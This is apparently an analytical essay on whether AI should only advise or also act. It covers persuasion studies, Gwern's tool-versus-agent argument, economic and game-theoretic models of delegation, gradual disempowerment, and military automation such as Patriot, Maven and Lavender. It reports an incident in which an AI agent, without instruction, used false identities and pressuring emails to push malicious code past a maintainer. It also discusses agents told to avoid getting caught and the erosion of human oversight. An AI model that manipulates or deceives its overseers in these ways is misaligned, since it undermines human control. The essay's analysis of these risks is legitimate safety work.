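If an adviser tried to sway its reader, would she notice? *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how persuasive current systems are. In the study, AI systems and skilled humans each tried to persuade members of the public who had signed up through an online research platform. The experts were competing with the AI systems, though people who read news of the study may think the AI persuaded the experts.

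The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

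| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points, compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

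The figure for AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from the second experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and could see what the AI would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

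In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage mainly to volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 conditions, persuasion also rose with the number of checkable factual claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase in persuasion.

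A designer could therefore make an advisory system less persuasive by limiting how much it writes. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as coached champions, and shorter advice leaves more out.

The most important finding for the safety argument is that participants in these conversations couldn't be relied on to catch a misleading adviser. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

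An officer or a laboratory manager might be harder to persuade than these participants, because she would know her subject and would usually know that the advice came from a machine. The participants were chatting with a stranger for about 14 minutes, often about policies in which they had no personal stake. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for a strike, because an officer could approve one within minutes of being misled.

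The study shows what AI systems can do when told to persuade, but not that an advisory system would try to persuade anyone without instructions. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) examines that possibility for people who supervise AI, such as a security engineer deciding what access to give a system. It opens with an incident from July 2026, in which an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test needed a human's approval to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent tried to talk the project's maintainer into accepting the code, though no one had instructed it to do so. The attempt failed because people were vigilant.

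Levy and colleagues also asked eight researchers to assess five scenarios. The researchers' estimates differed widely, largely because they disagreed about how well persuasion would work. Those who gave low estimates tended to cite safeguards such as monitoring software, while some who gave high estimates seemed to assume the safeguards had already failed. Levy and colleagues haven't yet run their proposed experiments on people, so nobody knows how far the debating results apply to trained supervisors. A bad argument could even improve safety by making a supervisor suspicious.

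### Good advice that makes everyone worse off

Advice can do harm even if it is honest and every reader judges it correctly. Gwern uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue against him. Google Maps only gives directions, but many drivers follow them, and this changes the traffic. The result can be Braess's paradox, in which a new shortcut slows everyone down.

In the textbook version, 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

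A navigation app then finds a back street that takes almost no time and connects the two narrow roads. The first driver to use it needs 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Soon all 4,000 use it, both narrow roads are full, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who returned to an old route would need 85. So the app's advice remains correct for each driver, but everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before.

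The app could avoid this by predicting the effect of its own advice and sending some drivers the slower way. But then it would be choosing what to tell people for the sake of the outcome, which an adviser without goals was not supposed to do. The 2025 Scientist AI paper suggests making predictions as if the system didn't exist or had no influence. This removes any incentive to make a forecast come true, but in the town the forecast would be wrong, since the back street is fast only as long as nobody hears about it. The 2026 design allows a compromise in which the predictor estimates what would happen if an answer were released, and separate code, which people can audit, decides whether to release it.

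### What advice-only use still prevents

Even if the critics are right about all of this, an advisory system would be safer than an agent with the same abilities, provided that technical barriers keep it from acting. It couldn't copy itself to another computer, move money or launch a missile. The agent in the July incident set up false identities and sent emails to put pressure on the maintainer. An advisory system could have applied pressure only through its conversation with the person consulting it.

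Requiring human approval also limits how fast errors accumulate. If one in ten of a system's proposals is bad and an officer can approve at most 20 a day, she will sign about two bad ones a day even if she never reads them. An agent that makes 2,000 decisions an hour with the same error rate will make about 200 bad ones in the first hour. (These rates are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic for software.) Her slowness gives other people time to notice something is wrong and switch the system off. Even a quick glance will stop some absurd mistakes, such as a proposal to strike her own headquarters. If nobody can reach her, no strike goes ahead, which is safer except where failing to act is the danger.

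Limiting AI to advice does much less to protect against people who want to do harm. Karnofsky's argument was about whether the AI would trick its user, but someone who asks for a plan to attack a power station may understand the plan perfectly well, be free to reject it, and still carry it out.

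## What do firms and states gain by removing the human step?

An advisory system stays advisory only while nobody connects it to software that carries out its advice. The company or ministry that owns it can often do this easily, and may do so to act faster, save wages or get better results. A government may also gain by removing officials who could refuse an order.

### The slowest step

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win out over advisory systems because they act better and learn better. The argument about acting is that customers want results rather than advice. A passenger wants to arrive and would happily do without directions. An investor wants profit, and she can't use a stock tip that is good for only a few microseconds if she has to place the order herself.

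When a person has to approve or carry out each recommendation, her share of the total time grows as the software gets faster. Computer engineers describe this with Amdahl's law. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. In Gwern's example, a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system. Making the software ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even software that took no time would only double the speed.

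Suppose the officer takes ten minutes to check each strike proposal, and the software that prepares it keeps improving:

| Software's time | Total with the officer | Total without her | How much faster without her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 101 times |

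The reviewer works just as fast in the last row as in the first, but keeping her now means giving up far more speed. An army could therefore keep its reviewers for good reasons one year and drop them a few years later, even if it still valued human judgement just as much.

The time saved by removing the human step matters only where delay does harm. A bank can hire ten clerks to check ten loan applications at once, which gets more applications through but doesn't shorten any applicant's wait. Few applicants would care whether the final check took ten minutes or six seconds. In trading and in some kinds of combat, a few seconds can decide the outcome, and hiring more reviewers doesn't make each review faster.

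Gwern also expects human reviewers to start making decisions worse. His evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested, but still contributed a great deal. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess players find out quickly when they are making play worse, because every game has a result. But an officer who refuses a strike may never learn whether she was right, so an army could misjudge whether its reviewers do harm or prevent it when deciding whether to keep them.

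### Do agents learn better?

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. In brief, this follows almost by definition, because an agent that only answers questions is a tool. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

A learner who chooses what to look at learns faster. An engineer looking for a single break in a cable with 1,024 segments can test any joint to see whether the signal gets that far. If she picks each joint after seeing the previous result, she can halve the search every time and find the break in 10 tests. If she has to choose all the joints in advance, she needs 1,023 tests to be sure. Gwern gives many examples of the same advantage from statistics and machine learning, such as medical trials that stop early once the answer is clear.

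Many of these choices, however, take place inside the computer. A system can choose which part of an image to examine, which examples to train on and how long to think, and still only advise, with no ability to launch a missile or move money. The argument is stronger when learning requires experiments in the outside world. If a system needs to choose each chemical test based on the result of the last one, its owner must either let it run the tests or have a person run them, and the person may become the slowest step.

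Language models only partly fit the argument, because they acquired much of their ability by predicting text people had written, without acting. Gwern himself had thought the possibility of a predictor starting to plan like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents. So a predictor can become quite capable without acting, but its owner may then find it easy to turn it into an agent.

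### RAND's estimate

To estimate how much a whole economy might gain, Sytsma (2025) compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045 in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. In "Tool World", AI only helps human researchers find new ideas, making each researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems also do research and ordinary work themselves, and firms can add more of them by buying computing power.

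In Tool World, output is *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65, where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. In Agent World, *L* becomes *L* + ω*N*, where *N* is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace, between 1 and 10. The human workforce grows by well under 1 per cent a year in both worlds, while *N* can grow as fast as firms buy and improve the hardware. *A* also rises faster because more agents are doing research.

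Nobody knows the true values of most of the model's AI parameters, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different combinations. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (5.8 per cent against 2.0) and a median of 2.6 points. By 2045, its GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, in which agents were inefficient and short of computing power, but only by about 0.1 points a year.

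Some runs with explosive growth pull up the 3.6 average. After twenty years, an economy growing at Agent World's median rate of 4.6 per cent would be only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2 per cent. That would still be a very large difference between two countries that started equal.

Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, do what people want and cause no social upheaval, so the result is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. The model also builds in the human bottleneck by making Tool World's growth depend on the number of people, which Sytsma acknowledges makes Agent World's lead unsurprising. Neither world includes the arrangement that matters most for a rule about human decisions, in which AI does nearly all the work and a person approves the result. The gap of 3.8 points therefore measures what an economy might gain by letting AI replace workers, not what it would lose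 by requiring human approval.

Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the lost output through 2045. The lower figure is for the most cautious planner. That is a low threshold if agents could cause a catastrophe. But the calculation assumes a single planner who weighs the gains and dangers for everyone, and neither a firm nor a defence ministry is in that position.

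### Two rivals

A firm or state with a competitor also has to consider what happens if it keeps humans in charge and the competitor doesn't. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to keep human approval or delegate to an agent. If both keep humans, each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains an advantage *b* but loses *c* to the drawbacks of delegating, including the accidents it can expect, and its rival loses *l*. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each ends up with −*c*.

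Let *b* be 5 and *l* be 6. (These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real rivals.) The outcome then depends on *c*:

| Cost of delegating | Rival keeps humans: delegate or keep | Rival delegates: delegate or keep | Stable outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *c* = 3 | 2 or 0 | −3 or −6 | Both delegate |
| *c* = 5.5 | −0.5 or 0 | −5.5 or −6 | Both keep humans, or both delegate |
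| *c* = 7 | −2 or 0 | −7 or −6 | Both keep humans |

With *c* at 3, each side does better by delegating, whatever the other does. So both delegate and end up with −3, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't require anyone to be reckless or misinformed. Each side may believe that the world would be better if both kept humans in charge.

With *c* at 5.5, each side wants to match the other. It delegates only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to delegate, a threshold given by (*c* − *b*)/(*l* − *b*). If *c* were 5.3, the threshold would be 30 per cent, as it was for the two commanders who dropped human approval after reading an alarming forecast. Rivals in this position can keep humans in charge as long as they trust each other to do so.

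When *c* is 7, keeping humans is better whatever the rival does. People who argue that competition will force everyone to delegate are therefore assuming that the drawbacks of delegating are small enough. If an agent is likely to bomb its owner's troops, an army gains nothing by being the first to use it.

### Who pays for the accidents?

In practice, *c* includes only the costs that the organisation expects to bear itself. Suppose delegation causes 7 units of harm on average, of which 4 fall on bystanders. If the firm never has to compensate them, its own cost is 3, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma with its competitors. If courts make it pay for all the harm, its cost is 7, and it should keep humans in charge. Liability can therefore remove the reason to delegate without a ban on agents.

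Liability works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the 7 units of expected cost come from a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs 700. A firm worth 300 can lose no more than 300, so its own expected cost is only 3, even if the law makes it liable for everything. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Requiring it to insure against the full 700 would help, if an insurer would sell the policy. A government at war may face no court that can make it pay.

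Still, the risk of rare disasters does deter some organisations. Gwern accepts that legal regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and worries about systematic failure, such as an enemy hacking an entire drone fleet, may slow or stop the adoption of agents in places. A thousand drones running the same software may share a flaw and all fail on the same day, which is unlikely to happen with a thousand pilots. An air force that takes this risk seriously might keep pilots even if the software were better on an average day.

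### Selection without a plan

Even if most organisations prefer to keep humans in charge, those that don't may outcompete the rest. Hendrycks (2023) develops this idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are not specific to living things. The members of a population must differ from one another, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

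AI systems can meet all three conditions for natural selection. Firms adapt them to different tasks and give them different restrictions. Developers build new systems from the code, data and designs of old ones. Customers adopt some systems more than others because those systems are cheaper, more accurate or harder to remove. Traits that help a system spread then become more common, whether or not anybody wanted them.

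Hendrycks imagines one firm that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms will copy the instruction. Competition would also erode human oversight. Overseers check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm removes the checks to save money. Then it gives the agent vaguer instructions, such as to design a whole marketing campaign, and access to bank accounts to carry them out. Firms that refuse to do this lose business to competitors that do.

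The three conditions are too easy to meet to prove much by themselves. Hendrycks notes that web browsers evolved this way too, and people remained in charge of them. For the argument to work, the traits that spread must also be ones that people don't want and fail to weed out. Farmers have bred cattle for docility because they could see which animals were dangerous. Evasive agents do well only where the authorities are bad at catching them, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on how well people can detect misconduct.

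Hendrycks cites the history of AI research as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of the chess computer Deep Blue. Developers later turned to neural networks that learn from data, which performed better but were much harder to understand. This shift shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that an army would give up control of its missiles. Hendrycks also accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could suspend the competition.

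Delegation would spread slowly through growth alone. If a tenth of the world economy grew at 5.8 per cent a year and the rest at 2.0 per cent, the averages in Sytsma's two worlds, the faster-growing part would take about 60 years to reach half of the total. Delegation could spread by imitation in only a few years. But a firm's managers decide whether to imitate a competitor, and liability or public anger can still affect their decision.

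### When institutions no longer need people

Hendrycks worries about agents that deceive people and seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system did either. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
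2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If they come to depend on AI instead, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the law to become wealthier.
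6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to influence outcomes and, in the end, even to feed themselves.

A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and have less need to attend to their citizens. Rulers also depend on police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI system that its owner successfully controls would not refuse on grounds of conscience. The chance that a person will refuse is a reason to require human approval, but it also gives some rulers a reason to remove that requirement.

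Other institutions could step in. If workers lost their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues consider this objection and reply that people would then depend on the state when it no longer depended on them. This is a real danger, but it doesn't show that the remedy would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so a state's existing institutions seem to matter as well as where its money comes from.

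Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects anticipation of very advanced AI alone to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

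Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how strong the resistance might be. They do explain that it could fail because the companies that gain from automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Conflict could also slow automation or speed it up. For example, a general strike might force a government to keep people in their jobs, or it might convince employers that they need workers who can't strike. His objection makes any particular story of gradual decline less likely, but it leaves open how likely a handover is by some other route.

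### Reasons to keep people in charge

Organisations are often slow to adopt technology that would benefit them. In slides for a World Bank conference in 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reported that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but his explanation doesn't depend on them. Firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, as factories did when they switched to electricity, and sometimes laws and customs also have to change. This process can take decades, as it did with self-driving cars.

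Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so AI can't overcome them just by improving its own design. A hospital's licensing rules, for example, don't change when its software improves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. For decisions about delegating to AI, the pace of adoption matters more than whether AI is called "normal". Slow adoption gives governments time to make rules, but it doesn't remove the incentive to delegate, which may grow while they deliberate.

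A firm may also have a lasting reason to keep people in charge, because they try harder when the decision is theirs. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), modelled an employer who can give the final decision to either an employee or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants. But the employee can discover things the AI doesn't know and, like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, she works harder if she has the final decision. When the employer needs that effort, he is more likely to leave her in charge and invests less in making the AI reliable.

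A better AI can make the results worse. In an invented example, an AI makes the wrong hiring decision in 20 per cent of cases and an alert manager catches three-quarters of its mistakes, which leaves the firm with an error rate of 5 per cent. The firm then buys a system that is wrong in only 10 per cent of cases. The manager sees fewer mistakes and stops checking, so the error rate doubles to 10 per cent. Unless the firm can keep her alert, a new system has to be wrong in fewer than 5 per cent of cases to be an improvement.

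An employer could also choose an AI that the employee disagrees with. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article about the model, a manager who prefers to hire people like himself might read every application more carefully if an unbiased AI kept recommending others. But he would be looking for reasons to overrule it, so the firm would gain his effort but might not remove his bias. If the firm let the AI overrule him, he would lose his motivation.

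According to the model, firms have a selfish reason to keep human decisions, even without regulation. But this reason holds only while the employee's effort improves the decisions. Once an AI is nearly always right without help, as happened in chess, the employer no longer needs to motivate anyone to correct it.

### The forecast of 2012

In 2012, Karnofsky both recommended tools and predicted them, writing that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". The 2023 online discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* compared his forecast with Gwern's. One contributor credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI, whose products mostly produced text and images on request, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

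The agents that companies sell in 2026 support that verdict, since they write, run and correct software while a person checks only some of the steps. Karnofsky's forecast was about AGI, and people still disagree about whether any current system qualifies, so it hasn't strictly failed. But it was wrong as a guide to what developers would build as their systems became more capable. Purely advisory products were the default for only a few years, though many people still use chatbots that way.

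Developers took models that answered questions and connected them to software that acts. This exploited the separation between Karnofsky's two instructions, but in the opposite direction from the one he hoped for. Gwern predicted this, and his economic argument explains it well, since customers will pay more for finished work than for instructions on how to do it. His argument about learning has less support, because language models learned so much from text alone.

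Agents also turned out to be easier to instruct than some researchers had feared. Another contributor to the 2023 discussion recalled an old thought experiment in which a machine told to fill a cauldron takes the order so literally that it floods the room. A language model usually interprets an instruction as the person meant it, which makes *c* look smaller to a buyer and delegation more attractive. But an agent can interpret a request correctly and still pursue it in ways nobody wanted, as the one in the July 2026 cybersecurity test did.

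## Does the speed of war push commanders to hand over decisions?

Delay in war can get people killed, so commanders may have a stronger reason than employers to take people out of the decision. They may run short of time because a missile arrives before anyone can react, an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, or a staff has more targets than it can examine. These pressures lead commanders to hand different parts of the decision to machines, and not all of them require a weapon that chooses its own targets.

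### Seconds to react

A rocket flying at 600 metres a second covers six kilometres in ten seconds. If a radar detects it six kilometres away and an operator needs eight seconds to read the screen and press a button, the interceptor has two seconds left to reach it. Armies and navies have therefore used defensive systems with an automatic mode since the 1980s, and at least 30 countries operate them. Once a crew switches the mode on, the system detects incoming missiles or shells, chooses which to shoot at and fires, while the crew watches and can intervene.

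By giving permission in advance, a commander openly hands the machine both the choice and the execution of each shot. The machine therefore gets both formal and effective authority over each shot, although the commander still decides when to switch the mode on. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes most of these weapons as automatic rather than autonomous. They are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, and they fire at objects within tightly set limits. But some also fire back at the source of an attack, where there may be people.

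During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew received no friendly identification signal and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

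On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track had alarmed the commanders, who ordered the launchers readied. They meant only to prepare to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had formal authority to fire and used it, but the software's classification determined the outcome. In the Hornet's case, the system also had formal permission to fire because it was in automatic mode, though nobody intended to use that mode then.

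The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even with a very low error rate the batteries could shoot down a friendly plane. The board recommended giving operators more control.

### When the signal is lost

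In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals that operators use to steer drones. An operator may have a clear picture for several kilometres and lose it just before impact. One remedy is to let her mark a target while the link still works and have software on the drone follow it for the last stretch. The drone then carries out the attack on its own. If a bus drives up, the attack stops only if the drone can recognise the bus and turn away. But the operator still chose the target, so she keeps both formal and effective authority over that choice.

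Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, down from nearly seven. This gives an army that is short of drones and pilots a reason to buy the software.

A drone that has lost contact could also search an area and choose a target itself. The machine would then have both kinds of authority over the individual strike, within the area and target types a commander had set. Choosing a target is technically harder than following one, because the software has to find a vehicle that its crew has hidden. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said that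 automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

The best public evidence suggests that autonomous strikes have happened but remain uncommon. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Activists cited in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV in November 2026 say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some cases in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), but its definition is broad enough to include the missile defences of the 1980s.

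Most of these statements come from manufacturers, who may want to impress customers, and campaigners, who want governments to act. Both describe limited use, which makes that claim more believable, though an army might have reasons to keep wider use secret.

Operators can also keep control despite jamming, so it doesn't force an army to let the drone decide. Both armies fly drones that trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and steering commands and is immune to radio jamming. These drones are popular even though the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees.

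### More targets than people can check

A staff that must examine hundreds of targets a day faces a backlog even if no single target is urgent. It hands AI the early steps of gathering information, framing options and making recommendations. An officer still makes the final choice, but has less time for each target.

The company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the US military. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other sources on one map and puts a yellow box around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven with about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

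Some of that saving does not reduce human judgement. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the 2,000, they did as much analysis as 60 people who did nothing else. Twenty people could do only a third as much, even if the software collected all their data. Human analysis per target would therefore fall by two-thirds if the two cells handle the same number of targets. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without lowering the quality of judgement, but on these figures the software would have to do some of the judging.

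The most detailed allegations of brief human checks concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that commanders constantly pressed for more targets. Officers had permission to adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind them. Some spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, though a sample check had shown that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

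At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of ordinary working days. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. (The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.)

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify or predict who was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial and the allegations are partly about different things, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. But nobody can conduct an independent examination in 20 seconds. If the officers were telling the truth, effective authority over who counted as a militant passed to the software, with their superiors' approval, while people kept formal authority over each strike. If the military's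 account describes what happened in practice, people kept both kinds of authority.

### A school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven, according to CSIS. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, cites reports that AI recommended, located and ranked targets, and assessed whether striking them would be legal. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said humans kept the final decision on what to strike and when.

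On the first day, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

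Early accounts disagreed about whether AI was to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted former officials who thought that people had compiled the faulty list, probably over many years, and that software might have caught the mistake. Officials involved in the investigation later told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven to catch it. These staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir responded that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

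These accounts are compatible. People made the original error, and other people showed automation bias by assuming that a machine would find it. The officers kept formal authority, and effective authority didn't clearly pass to the AI, because the public accounts don't show that Maven had assessed whether the building was a school. The outcome depended on an old database entry that neither the staff nor the software had checked properly.

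The Minab school was a fixed site, so the enemy had not set the deadline for striking it. According to the officials, the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays their account that Maven helped cut hours of work to minutes, and that no member of the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Commanders can have good reasons for a large first strike, since the enemy may disperse after it. But they could have left fixed sites for the second day, whereas a crew under missile attack can't delay its response.

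The speed may also have achieved less than they hoped. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein argues that leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November.

### When two fast systems meet

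In Iran and Gaza, one side had most of the technology. Writers on military stability fear what speed could do when both sides automate. Each side, worried about being slower, would delegate more, as in the game between two rivals. Their systems would then react to each other faster than people could step in. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares this possible "flash war" to the flash crashes that trading programs have caused in financial markets.

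Altmann and Sauer illustrate the first part of the argument with a 2016 statement by Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense. Work said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare, but he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

In one scenario, two swarms of drones face each other during a crisis. Each swarm's software must respond to signs of an attack within a split second, or the swarm may be lost. One system mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other fires back. Neither army could have tested this encounter in advance, because neither has the other's software.

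Something similar happened harmlessly on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook up to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made some commercial sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every round.

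Suppose two drone swarms each answer an attack with 20 per cent more force than they received. After each has replied once, the force has grown by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. If each such round takes two seconds and the commanders need 30 seconds to understand what is happening and call each other, there will be 15 rounds before they can act. The force will by then have grown about 240-fold, unless the drones run out first. If both sides answered with 20 per cent less force, the fighting would die down. It would also die down, more slowly, if one side answered with 20 per cent less and the other with 20 per cent more, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. These numbers are invented, but they show that escalation depends on how the two sides' rules combine as well as on their speed. A cautious army could program restraint if it were willing to risk losing the first exchange.

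Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority can suspend a war between two states the way a stock exchange can suspend trading when prices collapse. During the Cold War, people had at least a few minutes to check false alarms of nuclear attack.

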